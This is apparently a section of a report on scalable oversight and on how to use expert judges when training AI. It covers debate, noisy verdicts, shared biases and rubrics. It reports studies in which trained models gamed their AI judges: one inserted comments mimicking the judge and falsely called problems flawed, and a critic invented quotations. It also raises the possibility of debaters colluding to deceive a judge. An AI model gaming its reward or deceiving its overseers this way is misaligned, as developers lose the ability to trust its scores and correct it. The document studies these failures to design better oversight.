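In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. They modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on. If any step fails, the whole chain fails. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate and 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, such as finding hidden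 backdoors in code.

The comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge who guesses between two sides in a single debate is right half the time. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

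None of the debate experiments described here is known to have used subject experts as judges. Khan and colleagues hid the text from their judges, Carro and colleagues recruited people without the relevant expertise, and Elasky and colleagues and Engels and colleagues both used AI models. An expert should be better than these judges at checking a critic's claims but has less to learn from those claims. If Elasky and colleagues' conditions apply to people, debate should help experts find errors in long outputs about as much as one AI critique does. This prediction would be wrong if adding rebuttals to a critique raised the share of errors that experts find by more than about ten percentage points.

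### What random errors cost in training

Suppose output A is better than output B, and a judge picks A with probability q. Count each verdict as +1 for A and −1 for B. A perfect judge would average 1, and this one averages

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The scatter in an average of n verdicts is proportional to 1/√n. A developer therefore needs about 1/(2q − 1)² times as many comparisons to detect the weaker signal as clearly as a perfect judge's. This assumes that q is the same whatever the outputs contain, that errors are independent, and that the system learns only a little from each comparison.

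A developer without an answer key can't observe q but, under the same assumptions, can infer it from how often two judges agree, as with the TASTE proposals. If A is the agreement rate, (2q − 1)² = 2A − 1, so noise multiplies the number of verdicts needed by 1/(2A − 1).

| Chance that a verdict is right | Agreement between two judges | Comparisons needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
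| 90% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 62.5% | 4 times |
| 60% | 52% | 25 times |

The AI safety researchers in TASTE agreed on 53% of pairs before discussion, which implies that training needs about 17 times as many comparisons. Collecting them is expensive, but the extra data can make up for the disagreement.

The extra judgments should usually go to new comparisons rather than repeat readings of the same pair. If q is 0.75, a majority of three judges is right 84% of the time, so the developer needs 2.1 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. But each comparison takes three verdicts, which brings the total to 6.3 times as many verdicts as with a perfect judge, compared with 4 times as many when one judge reads each pair. A company deciding whether to approve one trial design is in a different position, because it needs that particular verdict to be right.

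Noise also makes the outputs a company selects look better than they are. Suppose immunologists score many AI-written trial designs, and the average score is 60 and the highest is 80. If the scores have a reliability of 0.34, as journal referees' ratings do, only about 7 of the highest-scoring design's 20 extra points should be real, so its expected quality is about 67. This assumes that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, that the judges share no bias, and that the reliability figure comes from an equally varied set of designs. For similar outputs from one strong model, where reliability may be 0.1 to 0.2, only 2 to 4 of the 20 points would be real.

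### Training against a judge's biases

Averaging scores removes luck but not a bias that the judges share. Suppose again that 0.20 of the variation in scores reflects quality, and that 0.14 reflects a shared taste for confident prose. The best design's 20-point advantage would then consist of 4 points from quality, about 3 from prose and 13 from luck. After averaging, prose would account for about 40% of the remaining advantage.

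Training can make this worse because the system changes in response to the scores. If a judge gives one point per unit of real improvement and half a point per unit of polish, a change that adds three units of polish scores higher than one that adds one unit of real improvement. This holds even if the added polish makes the answer slightly less accurate. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge only teaches the system that judge's preferences more precisely.

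Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and others (2024), who showed that RLHF can produce convincing but factually flawed answers. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, observed reward hacking while training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training.

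Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. It learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

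Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is only about two points. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

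The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. That limit also restricts how well it can explain a subtle error. Even then, it learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Telling it to confirm correct solutions didn't change what it learned, because it got no reward for conceding. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. A rebuttal round helped with that judge but not with the standard one. Debate training also took more steps.

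Both the judge and the subject limit what this implies for experts. A mathematician would notice a solution that imitates the grader. But in RLHF the reward comes from a model that predicts experts' preferences, so the system can exploit that model's mistakes as well as the experts'. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble detecting plausible but wrong arguments on questions with no clear answer, such as whether a research proposal is promising.

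### Narrower questions

Asking experts about specific features of an output should raise agreement more than any other change, judging by the clinicians who used a 30-item form. Some evidence suggests that it also raises accuracy. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models look for their exact point of disagreement and change their answers if persuaded. Weaker AI judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. Part of that gain comes from the models settling the question themselves, and the method assumes that the models are honest.

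Narrow questions can leave out important aspects of quality. In Scale Labs' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using a rubric preferred the model trained on it, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Training had made responses more complete and more likely to include required items, but less factually correct, relevant and concise. A company should therefore also collect some overall ratings and keep them out of training. If rubric scores rise while those ratings fall, the rubric has stopped measuring quality.

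Splitting a review into many checks can also cause sound work to fail. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows that each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true one another chance to fail. If an expert gets each of 20 checks right 98% of the time and one failure means rejection, a sound trial design passes only 67% of the time. The paper also cites experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Judgments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Someone still has to read the whole design, and a failed check should lead to a second look before a rejection.

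### Independent verdicts and hidden sources

Carro and colleagues' results strengthen the case for recording each expert's verdict before any discussion, since voting captured the benefit of having several judges and discussion only increased confidence. Recording verdicts first takes a few minutes per item, but having several experts read everything multiplies the total expert time. Discussion afterwards can still be worthwhile for correcting misreadings.

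Hiding which system wrote an output removes the effect of reputation, which was large for Vernon Smith's paper, but it also hides some useful information about the system's record. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest also removing any passage where a system comments on its own grading. In debates, the company should vary which side comes first, because order strongly affected the small AI judges.

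### Known answers and reported disagreement

Kenton and colleagues could see that accuracy was falling behind the reward only because they had the correct answers. A company that trains on experts' ratings needs a similar check. It can use outputs in which it has planted faults, or outputs it can verify by other means.

Such checks use expert time without producing new labels. If experts catch 30% of the faults in 100 test outputs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. At two hours per output, the test takes 200 hours. The company also has to update the test with outputs from the current system, since a system in training may have learned tricks that don't appear in last month's test.

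Finally, the company should keep each expert's verdict and report how often they disagreed. If the experts split evenly on a pair of outputs, the company should not train on it as a clear win for either. When they disagree over values, as the psychiatrists did about disclaimers, the company should make the decision itself. To measure agreement, it needs two experts to judge at least some of the same items. If they agree on 65 of 100 shared comparisons, training on their noisy verdicts could take anywhere from about 2 to 9 times the data a perfect judge would need. With 1,000 shared comparisons at the same rate of agreement, the range narrows to about 3 to 4 times.
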